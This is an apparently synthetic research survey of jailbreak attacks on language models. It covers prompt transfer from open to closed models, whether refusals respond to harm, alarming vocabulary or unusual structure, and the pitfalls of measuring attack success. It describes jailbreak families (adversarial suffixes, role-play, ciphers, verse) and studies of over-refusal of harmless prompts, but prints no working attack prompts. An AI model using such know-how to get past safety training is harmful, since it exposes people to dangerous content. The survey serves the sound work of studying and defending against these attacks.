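# Transferred jailbreak prompts and what language model refusals respond to

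## Jailbreaks, transfer and three things a refusal could respond to

A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request that someone has altered or wrapped in other text so that a language model trained to refuse such requests answers it. A prompt written for one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer, but often it does not. Whether it transfers depends partly on what a refusal responds to. A model might refuse because of the harm an answer would do, because of alarming words in the request, or because the request has an unusual shape. These features tend to occur together in training data, so a model's behaviour on ordinary harmful requests reveals little about which of them causes it to refuse.

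### How a chat model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, picking up facts, languages and skills along the way. The resulting base model continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Safety training, the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, usually relies on two methods.

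In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts, write or generate the response they want for each, and train the model to imitate it. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

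Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the target, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Most of the pairs are ordinary questions with helpful answers, and some match a harmful request with a refusal. The formula has no term for harm, so the model learns whatever features of $x$ make a refusal the likely continuation.

A model learns to refuse from a fairly small number of examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals often need to make up only about 5% of the training pairs to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts, a result that goes back to Bianchi and colleagues in 2023. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One safety set supplies 10,957 of them, about half of one percent.

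The next stage, preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, so that the model can learn to favor a refusal over a harmful answer. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, developers fitted a separate reward model to rankings of the assistant's outputs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, according to *RISA* (2026). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three phases for OLMo 2: supervised fine-tuning on 939,104 prompts, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) followed that recipe for their own models but stopped before the reinforcement learning, which adds no safety data. Their refusal examples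 came from three public datasets in the fine-tuning phase.

Refusal seems to be largely new at this point in training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared saved copies of OLMo-3 from across its training. The model's internal representation of moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, but the internal signal behind refusal had only a weak precursor in the base model. Developers can start safety training earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) built regular safety reflection into pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the base model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which it gave a harmful answer, fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% with a variant of the method.

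### Jailbreak prompts and transfer

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ in place of a prompt P that asks for something the model's developers trained it to avoid. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P, so a confused or irrelevant reply does not count.

The modifications fall into a few broad families. Some add a string of near-nonsense found by automated search. Some set up a role-play or persona for the model. Others encode the request in a cipher or translate it into a language that is rare in training data, and others change its style, for instance from prose to verse. Chatbot users invent many such tactics without help from researchers. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in logged user conversations, grouped into some 5,700 clusters.

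A jailbreak prompt made for one model (the source model) has transferred if the same text also gets a harmful answer from another model (the target model).

Transfer matters mostly because some models are open and others closed. Anyone can download an open model, examine its internal calculations and try prompts on it indefinitely, unmonitored by any company. A closed model is available only through a chat window or a programming interface, where its developer can log attempts and suspend accounts. If a prompt transfers, the attacker can do all the preparation on the open model before using the prompt on the closed one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that prompts have transferred from open to closed models. It also considers using transfer defensively, by having a small model try each prompt before the large one receives it.

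Reports differ on how reliably jailbreaks transfer between models. Zou and colleagues claimed in 2023 that a single machine-found string could work across many models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) calls transfer highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training. This inconsistency would be expected if each model had learned its own cues for refusing, since a prompt that avoids one model's cues could still trigger another's. If all models responded to the harm in a request, a disguise would have to keep each of them from detecting that harm.

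### The mismatched-generalization hypothesis

The question of what refusals respond to grew out of an explanation Wei and colleagues offered in 2023. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities, such as reading a cipher, that no refusal example covered. It can understand and follow a harmful request written in cipher, but it has never learned to refuse requests in that form. Wei and colleagues used the term "mismatched generalization" for this failure of safety training to generalize as widely as the model's abilities.

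Their evidence included 32 harmful prompts from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the companies deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-4 answered 3% of the prompts in plain English, and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the same requests were written in a standard text encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and another 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not read the encoding. The more capable models were vulnerable because they could read it, and Wei and colleagues expected larger models to develop more such weaknesses unless safety training kept pace.

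They could confirm the hypothesis only indirectly because neither company had published its safety data, though it was plausible that the data lacked encoded requests. They also proposed a separate failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its safety training. This could explain jailbreaks in ordinary English. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on both ideas. Angell and colleagues think gaps in the safety data are only part of the explanation. They found that strong jailbreak prompts transfer more reliably between models with similar internal representations, and they infer a more basic flaw in how models represent their input.

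The hypothesis has nevertheless lasted, and *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) applies it to poetry. The open model Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of harmful requests in prose and 46.92% of those in verse. Verse is familiar to a model trained on a large part of the internet, so "outside the safety data" must mean something subtler here than an unreadable code. The hypothesis also predicts where refusals will fail without specifying which cue the model learned to respond to when it does refuse.

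### Harm, alarming vocabulary or unusual structure

The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts that ask for the same technical information about a pyrotechnic device. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other hints a little more at bad intent. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second. The prompts differed in surface form (vocabulary, style and structure) but had identical harmful content, meaning what an answer would bring about. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to the product of a response's helpfulness and safety scores, so a clearly unsafe answer earned nothing however innocent the question looked.

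Training on refusals can easily cause this kind of mistake, because most of the text in a harmful request is harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part from harmful training requests. Before fine-tuning, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.63% of the resulting harmless requests. It refused all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone, and 71.37% when harmless examples made up four-fifths of the training weight.

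Four kinds of prompt help to separate the possible triggers:

- A harmful and plain prompt asks for something dangerous in the obvious words and an ordinary sentence.
- A harmful and disguised prompt asks for the same thing in an odd structure, with no alarming word in it.
- A harmless and alarming prompt uses frightening vocabulary innocently, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process.
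- A harmless and oddly structured prompt might be a request for a bread recipe inside an elaborate role-play.

If refusals respond to harm, the model refuses both harmful prompts and answers both harmless ones. Developers want this, and there is some evidence that they get it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied harm and alarming words independently in small models and found that harm mattered most, though alarming words caused some refusals of harmless requests. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3 follows an internal signal of harm. Refusal in a Llama model drew on broader moral content, so what refusals respond to may differ between model families.

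If alarming vocabulary is the trigger, the model refuses the plain harmful prompt and the harmless alarming one, and it answers the other two. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, provide the most direct evidence that words have an effect of their own. They added one unrelated harm word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight of their models had answered. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one word with a milder synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points. The ranking of words by their effect also varied between models, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 against one reference model. If vocabulary determined refusals, this variation would make jailbreaks transfer unevenly.

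Researchers can deliberately train a model to refuse more often when a query contains a particular word. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 256 harmful queries and attached a refusal statement only to the about 51 that contained one chosen word, such as "steal". The models then complied less often with harmless queries containing that word, while their compliance with other queries hardly changed.

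If unusual structure triggers refusals, the model refuses both the disguised harmful prompt and the oddly structured harmless one, and answers the rest. Developers can produce this behaviour by accident when they train against jailbreaks. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two Llama models on safe responses to jailbreak prompts, many of them long role-plays. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked similar rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. An equal amount of training on plain harmless prompts raised it by no more than 10 points. Claude v1.3 may have been an early case. It refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, as well as a harmless control request in the same format.

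A prompt's structure can lower the refusal rate as well as raise it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-2-7B 1,000 harmful requests, and it refused 40% of them. When they put a sentence pattern typical of reasoning exercises before each request, refusals fell to 2.5%. A pattern from mathematics exercises, placed after the request, raised them to 65%. The effect of an odd structure may therefore depend on what content had that structure in the model's training data. The predictions below assume that oddity itself prompts a refusal.

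| If refusals respond to | Harmful and plain | Harmful and disguised | Harmless and alarming | Harmless and oddly structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of the request | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Alarming vocabulary | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Unusual structure | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |

Structure can at most add to some other trigger, because models also refuse plain harmful requests. In the control condition that Wei and colleagues ran, GPT-4 refused 94% of them and Claude v1.3 refused them all. Harm and vocabulary are harder to separate. A model responding to either would refuse a plain harmful prompt, so a test made up of such prompts cannot distinguish them. Disguised harmful prompts and harmless prompts with alarming words can. A model responding to harm would refuse the first kind and answer the second, while one responding to vocabulary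 would do the reverse. Many tests of over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) are made up of the second kind.

The same four kinds of prompt are useful in training. WildJailbreak, the dataset that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, contains 262,000 prompt-response pairs and covers all four kinds, so a model can't determine the right response from words or structure alone. This helps only partly. Gupta and colleagues mixed harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts into their training data in equal number, but the two models still refused 30–72% of such prompts afterwards, well above their rates before training.

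A model might answer a disguised harmful prompt because its refusals respond to something other than harm, or because it missed the harm, as GPT-3.5 Turbo would in a text it could not decode. Refusal rates don't distinguish between these two explanations. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) argues that, when requests are rewritten in another script, the model can recover the meaning but fails to act on it.

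## How transfer and refusal are measured

Two teams could test the same jailbreak prompts on the same two models and publish transfer rates that differ by more than a factor of two, without either making a mistake. They might divide by different totals or disagree about which answers are harmful. The number of responses they collect for each prompt can matter even more.

### Success rates, rises and carry-over

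Suppose a test has $n$ harmful requests, each wrapped in one jailbreak prompt. Let $s_i$ be 1 if prompt $i$ gets a harmful answer from the source model and 0 otherwise, and let $t_i$ record the same thing for the target. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the target gives a harmful answer to request $i$ when someone asks it plainly. The attack success rate on the target is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i$$

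The total $n$ is the number of requests, not attempts. Even if an attack tries hundreds of variants on one request, the result counts as a single success or failure, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026).

Some of those answers owe nothing to the jailbreak, because the target would have given them anyway. Subtracting baseline compliance, the share of requests that the target answers when asked plainly, leaves the rise:

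$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, report this difference throughout, with negative values set to zero.

The non-refusal rate is calculated like the attack success rate but counts every response that isn't a refusal, including useless ones. It also works for harmless prompts, where a low rate means over-refusal.

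Two more figures concern transfer itself. The baseline transfer rate is the attack success rate on the target when the prompts were made for the source and nobody has adapted them. ("Baseline" refers here to the lack of adaptation and has nothing to do with baseline compliance.) The carry-over rate looks only at prompts that worked on the source:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

This is close to how Angell and colleagues define transfer, as success on the source implying success on the target.

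Take 100 prompts, of which 40 succeed on the source, 30 on the target and 18 on both. The target answers 10 of the 100 requests when asked plainly. A paper could call any of the following its "transfer rate":

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline transfer rate | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Rise over baseline compliance | 30% − 10% | 20 points |
| Carry-over from source to target | 18 / 40 | 45% |
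| Share of prompts that succeed on both | 18 / 100 | 18% |

A team that wants to know how exposed the target is would report 30%, while one that wants to know how much the jailbreak added would report 20 percentage points. A third team might discard the 60 prompts that failed on the source before testing the target. It would then get 18 successes in 40 attempts and could accurately report a 45% success rate.

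The 45% transfer rate means little without comparing it to the 30% of all prompts that work on the target. If the two models' safety training failed independently, 30% of the 40 prompts that worked on the source, or 12, would also work on the target. In fact 18 did, and the six extra prompts are the evidence that the models share some weakness. If 45% of all the prompts had worked on the target, the same transfer rate would not be evidence of a shared weakness.

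Even the excess could arise simply because some requests are milder than others and both models answer the mild ones. If the 18 shared successes included all 10 requests that the target answers without the jailbreak, the jailbreak would be needed to explain only the other 8.

### Baseline compliance and the choice of requests

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested images designed to jailbreak models that accept pictures. GPT-5 answered 24% of harmful requests without the attack and 26% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 30% without it and 20% with it. Without the no-attack rates, the attack would look moderately successful on both models. The rule of setting negative rises to zero also hides the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the attack apparently made less likely to answer.

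High baseline compliance can mean that a model is unsafe, or that the requests aren't very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. The comparison had reported that models answered between 31% and 52% of these requests on the first plain attempt. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Requests like these raise both the measured success of every jailbreak and the measured rate of transfer, since most models will answer them.

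Repeated requests can also distort results. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, ask for bomb-making instructions. A single gap in a model's training on that subject could therefore count as 24 failures. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, contains 313 distinct requests that leading models refused when asked plainly and that have answers a person can check.

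### Judging the answers

A person or program has to decide whether each response is harmful. The simplest judge is a program that searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a success. This measures non-refusal, but papers have often published it as an attack success rate. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one such result, a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent.

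The gap between not refusing and helping can be large. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) compares versions of role-play prompts. In two of its conditions, the refusal rates were 23.6% and 23.7%, while the rates of harmful answers were 50.5% and 65.8%.

A guard model, a separate classifier trained to screen text for harm, can also serve as the judge. Meade and colleagues used one called Llama-Guard because they considered phrase matching brittle. Some guard models also label refusals. Chang and colleagues used WildGuard's refusal labels after checking them against their own labels on a sample of responses.

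StrongREJECT instead grades the answer. A language model receives the original request, the response and a scoring guide. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. Any other answer's score is the average of its specificity and convincingness ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, ratings of 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness become 0.75 and 0.25, so the answer scores 0.5. A rambling answer with no usable content also scores 0.

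Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores with human ratings. Five hired labelers rated 1,361 responses from four models to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and each response's human score is the median of its ratings. The table gives each judge's average error on the 0-to-1 scale and how well its ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse).

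| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Phrase matching did worse than inflate the numbers. The jailbreaks that it ranked highest tended to be ones that people ranked low.

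The good results at the bottom of the table should be interpreted cautiously. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit with 6,642 human labels in which four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, performed close to chance. The researchers first ran a version of the StrongREJECT judge over all the responses, and human labelers saw only those it flagged as harmful. The researchers then balanced harmful and harmless examples for the main comparison. Plain refusals, which any judge gets right, were therefore mostly missing. A judge can agree with people across a whole test and still be nearly useless on the doubtful cases. An attack success rate counts the flagged responses, so the errors don't cancel out.

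Errors can also differ between models, which is awkward for a study of transfer. Suppose the true success rate is $\alpha$. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. In their example two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one model it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. On the other the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. A source and a target could appear to differ by 14 points for no reason except their writing styles. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case, Claude 2.1, whose safe responses two judges often mistook for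 harmful ones, an error that was rare on other models.

### Jailbreaks that make the answers worse

Souly and colleagues suspected that phrase matching was so inaccurate because jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. An ordinary test can't show this, because a low score might come from reluctance or inability, so they ran two experiments that ruled out reluctance.

Two experiments tested whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The first applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent the results to Dolphin, a model trained to undo its earlier safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without any jailbreak, so a lower score has to reflect a worse answer. The second applied the same jailbreaks to 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of exam questions, and gave them to GPT-4o. These questions were harmless, so there was no reason for GPT-4o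 to refuse them. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models also tended to produce weaker answers from Dolphin and more wrong exam answers from GPT-4o.

The tendency is not a law. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, either by instruction or by fine-tuning, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. They define the loss as

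$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

Here BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answered under the jailbreak. One attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school maths, initially 94%, by 91%. Some of that loss may come from rewrites that garbled the question. Putting many examples of the forbidden behaviour in the prompt reduced accuracy only slightly. Across eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy.

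A graded score is the better measure of how dangerous a jailbreak is, since a wrong answer helps nobody. But it can mislead when the question is what refusals respond to. If a weak target model can't follow a prompt written in cipher, the attempt scores 0 and counts as a failed transfer, even though the model never refused. Non-refusal is a better measure for that question, because even a garbled answer shows that the model didn't refuse.

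### One response or many

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got different labels (refusal, partial answer or full answer) on different tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the label based on many responses 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some variation remained under greedy decoding, partly because of small differences in hardware arithmetic and partly because the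 judge was inconsistent. The models reliably refused most of these plain requests. Jailbreak prompts are more likely to fall near the boundary between refusal and compliance, where a single response is least informative.

One-response tests also limit how high carry-over can go. If each prompt in a set succeeds half the time, only about half of the prompts that succeed once will succeed again when replayed on the same model. A carry-over rate of 50% between two different models would look like weak transfer, even though replaying these prompts on the same model gives about the same rate.

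Collecting several responses helps, but then the researcher has to combine them. Angell and colleagues take $m = 10$ responses $r_1, \dots, r_m$ to each jailbreak prompt $\tilde{p}$ and score each one against the original request $p$. They compute both a mean, which they call the jailbreak's strength, and a maximum, which they call its success:

$$\mu(\tilde{p}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{Judge}(p, r_j) \qquad\qquad \delta(\tilde{p}) = \max_{j}\, \text{Judge}(p, r_j)$$

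A prompt that gets one perfect harmful answer and nine refusals in ten tries has a mean score of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. A prompt that gets a mediocre answer worth 0.6 every time has a mean and a maximum of 0.6. The second prompt is more dangerous if people try once, but the first is more dangerous if they are willing to try ten times.

The maximum grows quickly with the number of tries. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

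$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each response has a success probability $p$ of 1% and an attack gets $K$ = 392 responses per request, the chance of at least one success is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because, in a published comparison, one attack had that many responses per request and its rival had one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but those figures don't show which attack was better.

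Baseline compliance has to be measured by the same rule as the attack, including the number of tries. In the large comparison of jailbreaks, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31% of the 160 requests when asked plainly once. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked each request plainly 50 times at a high temperature, the model answered 83% of them at least once. The best jailbreak in that comparison had scored 88% with about 50 tries, under a slightly different judge. Most of its apparent advantage over plain asking came from the extra tries.

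Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one if it sees 100 of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for judge errors by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request from first place to last.

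Studies also differ in how long a response they allow, which is easy to overlook. Meade and colleagues limited responses to 64 tokens, perhaps 50 words, while Angell and colleagues allowed 384 and Chang and colleagues 512. A judge that sees only 64 tokens can't tell whether a response that begins by agreeing goes on to provide anything useful.

With several responses per prompt, researchers can compare two models without sorting prompts into successes and failures on the source. Angell and colleagues measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target, where success means a maximum score of at least 0.5. They use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.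 Chang and colleagues estimate each model's non-refusal rate on each prompt from 20 responses, then correlate the two models' rates across prompts. They correct the correlation for sampling noise so that two identical models would score 1.

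## Replaying prompts made for one model on other models

The most direct test of transfer is to send prompts made for one model, unchanged, to other models and count the harmful answers. Since 2023, such tests have found harmful answer rates from near zero to more than 90%. Part of that spread comes from differences in measurement, and much of the rest depends on which models the researchers chose as sources and targets.

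### The 2023 claim

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an automated search on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models. The search produced near-nonsense strings that made those models answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. They then added the strings to 388 requests they had not used in the search and sent them to five commercial models.

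| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two strings made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One string made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The success rate was close to 100% on several open models not used in the search. Zou and colleagues called transfer pervasive across the models they studied, and many later papers built on that result.

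The highest rates are in the bottom row, which counts a request as answered if any of four strings worked. With one short string, no commercial model went above 47.4%. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to answer each prompt, so in the bottom row it had up to 32 chances per request. Claude 2's rate hardly changed under any condition.

Some of the failures were requests for clarification, not refusals. A longer string raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to understand the prompt and responded with such a request.

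The strings also left the request's harmful content and alarming words intact, yet the models often stopped refusing. If refusal depended only on whether those words were present, the models would still have refused. The string may have kept the model from registering the harm or the words, or it may have blocked the refusal that would normally follow once the model registered them. A replay test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

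### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested the claim on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the journal version of their 2024 paper. Developers had used preference optimization to make six of them safer: two Gemma models, two Llama 2 chat models and two Starling models. The other seven were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat 3.5.

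Meade and colleagues repeated the search on three of the 2023 sets of source models, which combined Vicuna and Guanaco models. They made three strings for each set and measured how much the strings raised compliance above the baseline on 25 requests. The search had used the same requests, which should have favoured the attack.

On all six preference-optimized models, the average rise was close to zero for every set of source models. Results on the other seven were uneven. Strings made on Vicuna alone transferred to Guanaco-7B and Koala, and strings from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. The strings did not transfer to OpenChat 3.5, an exception among the seven. Two other automated attacks gave the same general pattern, and one of them writes fluent text, so the poor transfer was not limited to nonsense strings.

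Meade and colleagues also made strings for the preference-optimized models themselves, but these often failed even on the models they were made for. On Llama 2 13B Chat the average rise was 4 points, and two of the three strings made for both Llama 2 models got no harmful answers from either. Strings made for the 7B version did not transfer to the 13B version, or vice versa. This is weak evidence that the two models have different weaknesses, because a string that barely works on the model it was made for is unlikely to work on another model anyway.

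To find out why their results differed from those of 2023, Meade and colleagues repeated the earlier set-up, with randomly chosen requests from the original benchmark, the same search length, the same phrase-matching judge and the best of three strings. Transfer rates for Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and the two Vicuna models were similar to those of 2023, but they found no transfer to Llama 2 7B Chat. The 2023 abstract lists Llama 2 among the models that the attack affected, but Meade and colleagues note that the 2023 paper gives no transfer results for the 7B chat model. They attribute the disagreement to the wider range of models in their study.

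That explanation holds up fairly well, though the replication provides less evidence of transfer than it appears to. The replicated strings were made for Guanaco and Vicuna, so the high success rates on those two models don't show transfer. MPT-7B-Chat and Llama 2 were the only open models in the comparison on which transfer was tested, and their results were opposite. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

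The replication also addresses another possible cause, search length. Zou and colleagues had noticed that a long search can overfit a string to its source models, which makes it transfer less well. Meade and colleagues' main experiments ran on average more than three times as long as the 2023 search, which could have lowered their transfer rates. But Llama 2 was just as resistant to strings from the shorter search, so overfitting is unlikely to be the main reason.

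Strings transferred more easily to new requests than to new models. Strings made on fine-tuned models with one set of 25 requests also worked on those models for requests about hate speech or controversial topics, which were far from the original subjects. The strings therefore interfered with something that differed from model to model but was not specific to one kind of harm.

### Preference optimization or red-teaming

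The near-zero transfer to preference-optimized models could come from the training method. Meade and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B Chat and one of the Starling models with models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone. On five sets of plain harmful requests, several of the fine-tuned models were nearly as safe as the preference-optimized ones, and one gave fewer harmful answers than Starling. But under attack the two groups differed greatly. Early in the search, the attack had already raised the rate of harmful answers by 40 points or more on the fine-tuned models, while the rate on the two preference-optimized models had not risen. Strings made on other models also transferred to several of the fine-tuned models.

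Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B to imitate responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, the robust model built on the same base. The imitation refused plain harmful requests about as well as the original, but the adversarial strings easily jailbroke it. Pretraining can't explain the difference, since the two models share it. The imitation learned when to refuse in ordinary cases, but not whatever made the original's refusals withstand attacks.

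This could mean that preference optimization teaches more robust refusals, but the one controlled comparison that Meade and colleagues ran did not support that. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same safety dataset, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by DPO. Attacks succeeded as quickly and as often against the DPO version as against the other. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work well. OpenChat 3.5 also fits the theory poorly, because the strings failed to transfer to it even though it had no preference optimization for safety.

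The other possible explanation is the developers' red-teaming. Human testers had extensively attacked several of the preference-optimized models to improve their safety. Under the mismatched-generalization hypothesis, this should matter more than the training method, because the testers' prompts widen the range of forms in which the model has seen harmful requests. But human testers are unlikely to have typed strings of near-nonsense, so if red-teaming made these models robust, its effect must have spread well beyond the kinds of prompt the testers wrote.

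The released models trained with preference optimization also tended to have had larger safety efforts, so comparing released models can't separate the two effects. Only the DPO experiment holds the data fixed, and it suggests that preference optimization is not enough by itself. It doesn't show whether red-teaming data alone would be enough or whether both are needed.

### Four generations of Gemma

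Developers have reason to fix known weaknesses between generations of a model family. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested whether jailbreak prompts keep working across four generations of Google's Gemma models, from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 to a 31-billion-parameter model from 2026.

Mitra ran an automated search three times for each generation. Each run built a collection of prompts with up to 288 slots, spread over different tactics, encodings and categories of harm. Mitra then replayed every collection on the other three generations. A small language model judged the responses, and an attack counted as successful only if the response was harmful and not a refusal.

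Prompts succeeded 12.3–33.7% of the time on the generation they were made for, and 1.4–7.9% of the time on the others. For three of the four targets, the rates compare as follows:

| Target | Plain requests, harmful answers | Own prompts, harmful answers | Replayed prompts, harmful answers | Replayed prompts, non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 5.2% | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 49–52% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.3% | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 44–46% |
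| Gemma 4 | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 14–18% |

On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, prompts made for another generation got harmful answers less often than the plain requests in the first column, and on Gemma 1 they did about as well. The comparison is rough, because the plain test used all 400 requests in the benchmark and each collection held its own selection. But it gives no sign that the replayed disguises worked better than simply asking. They may have made harmful answers less likely, since most of the slots called for encoded text, which a target model may read badly.

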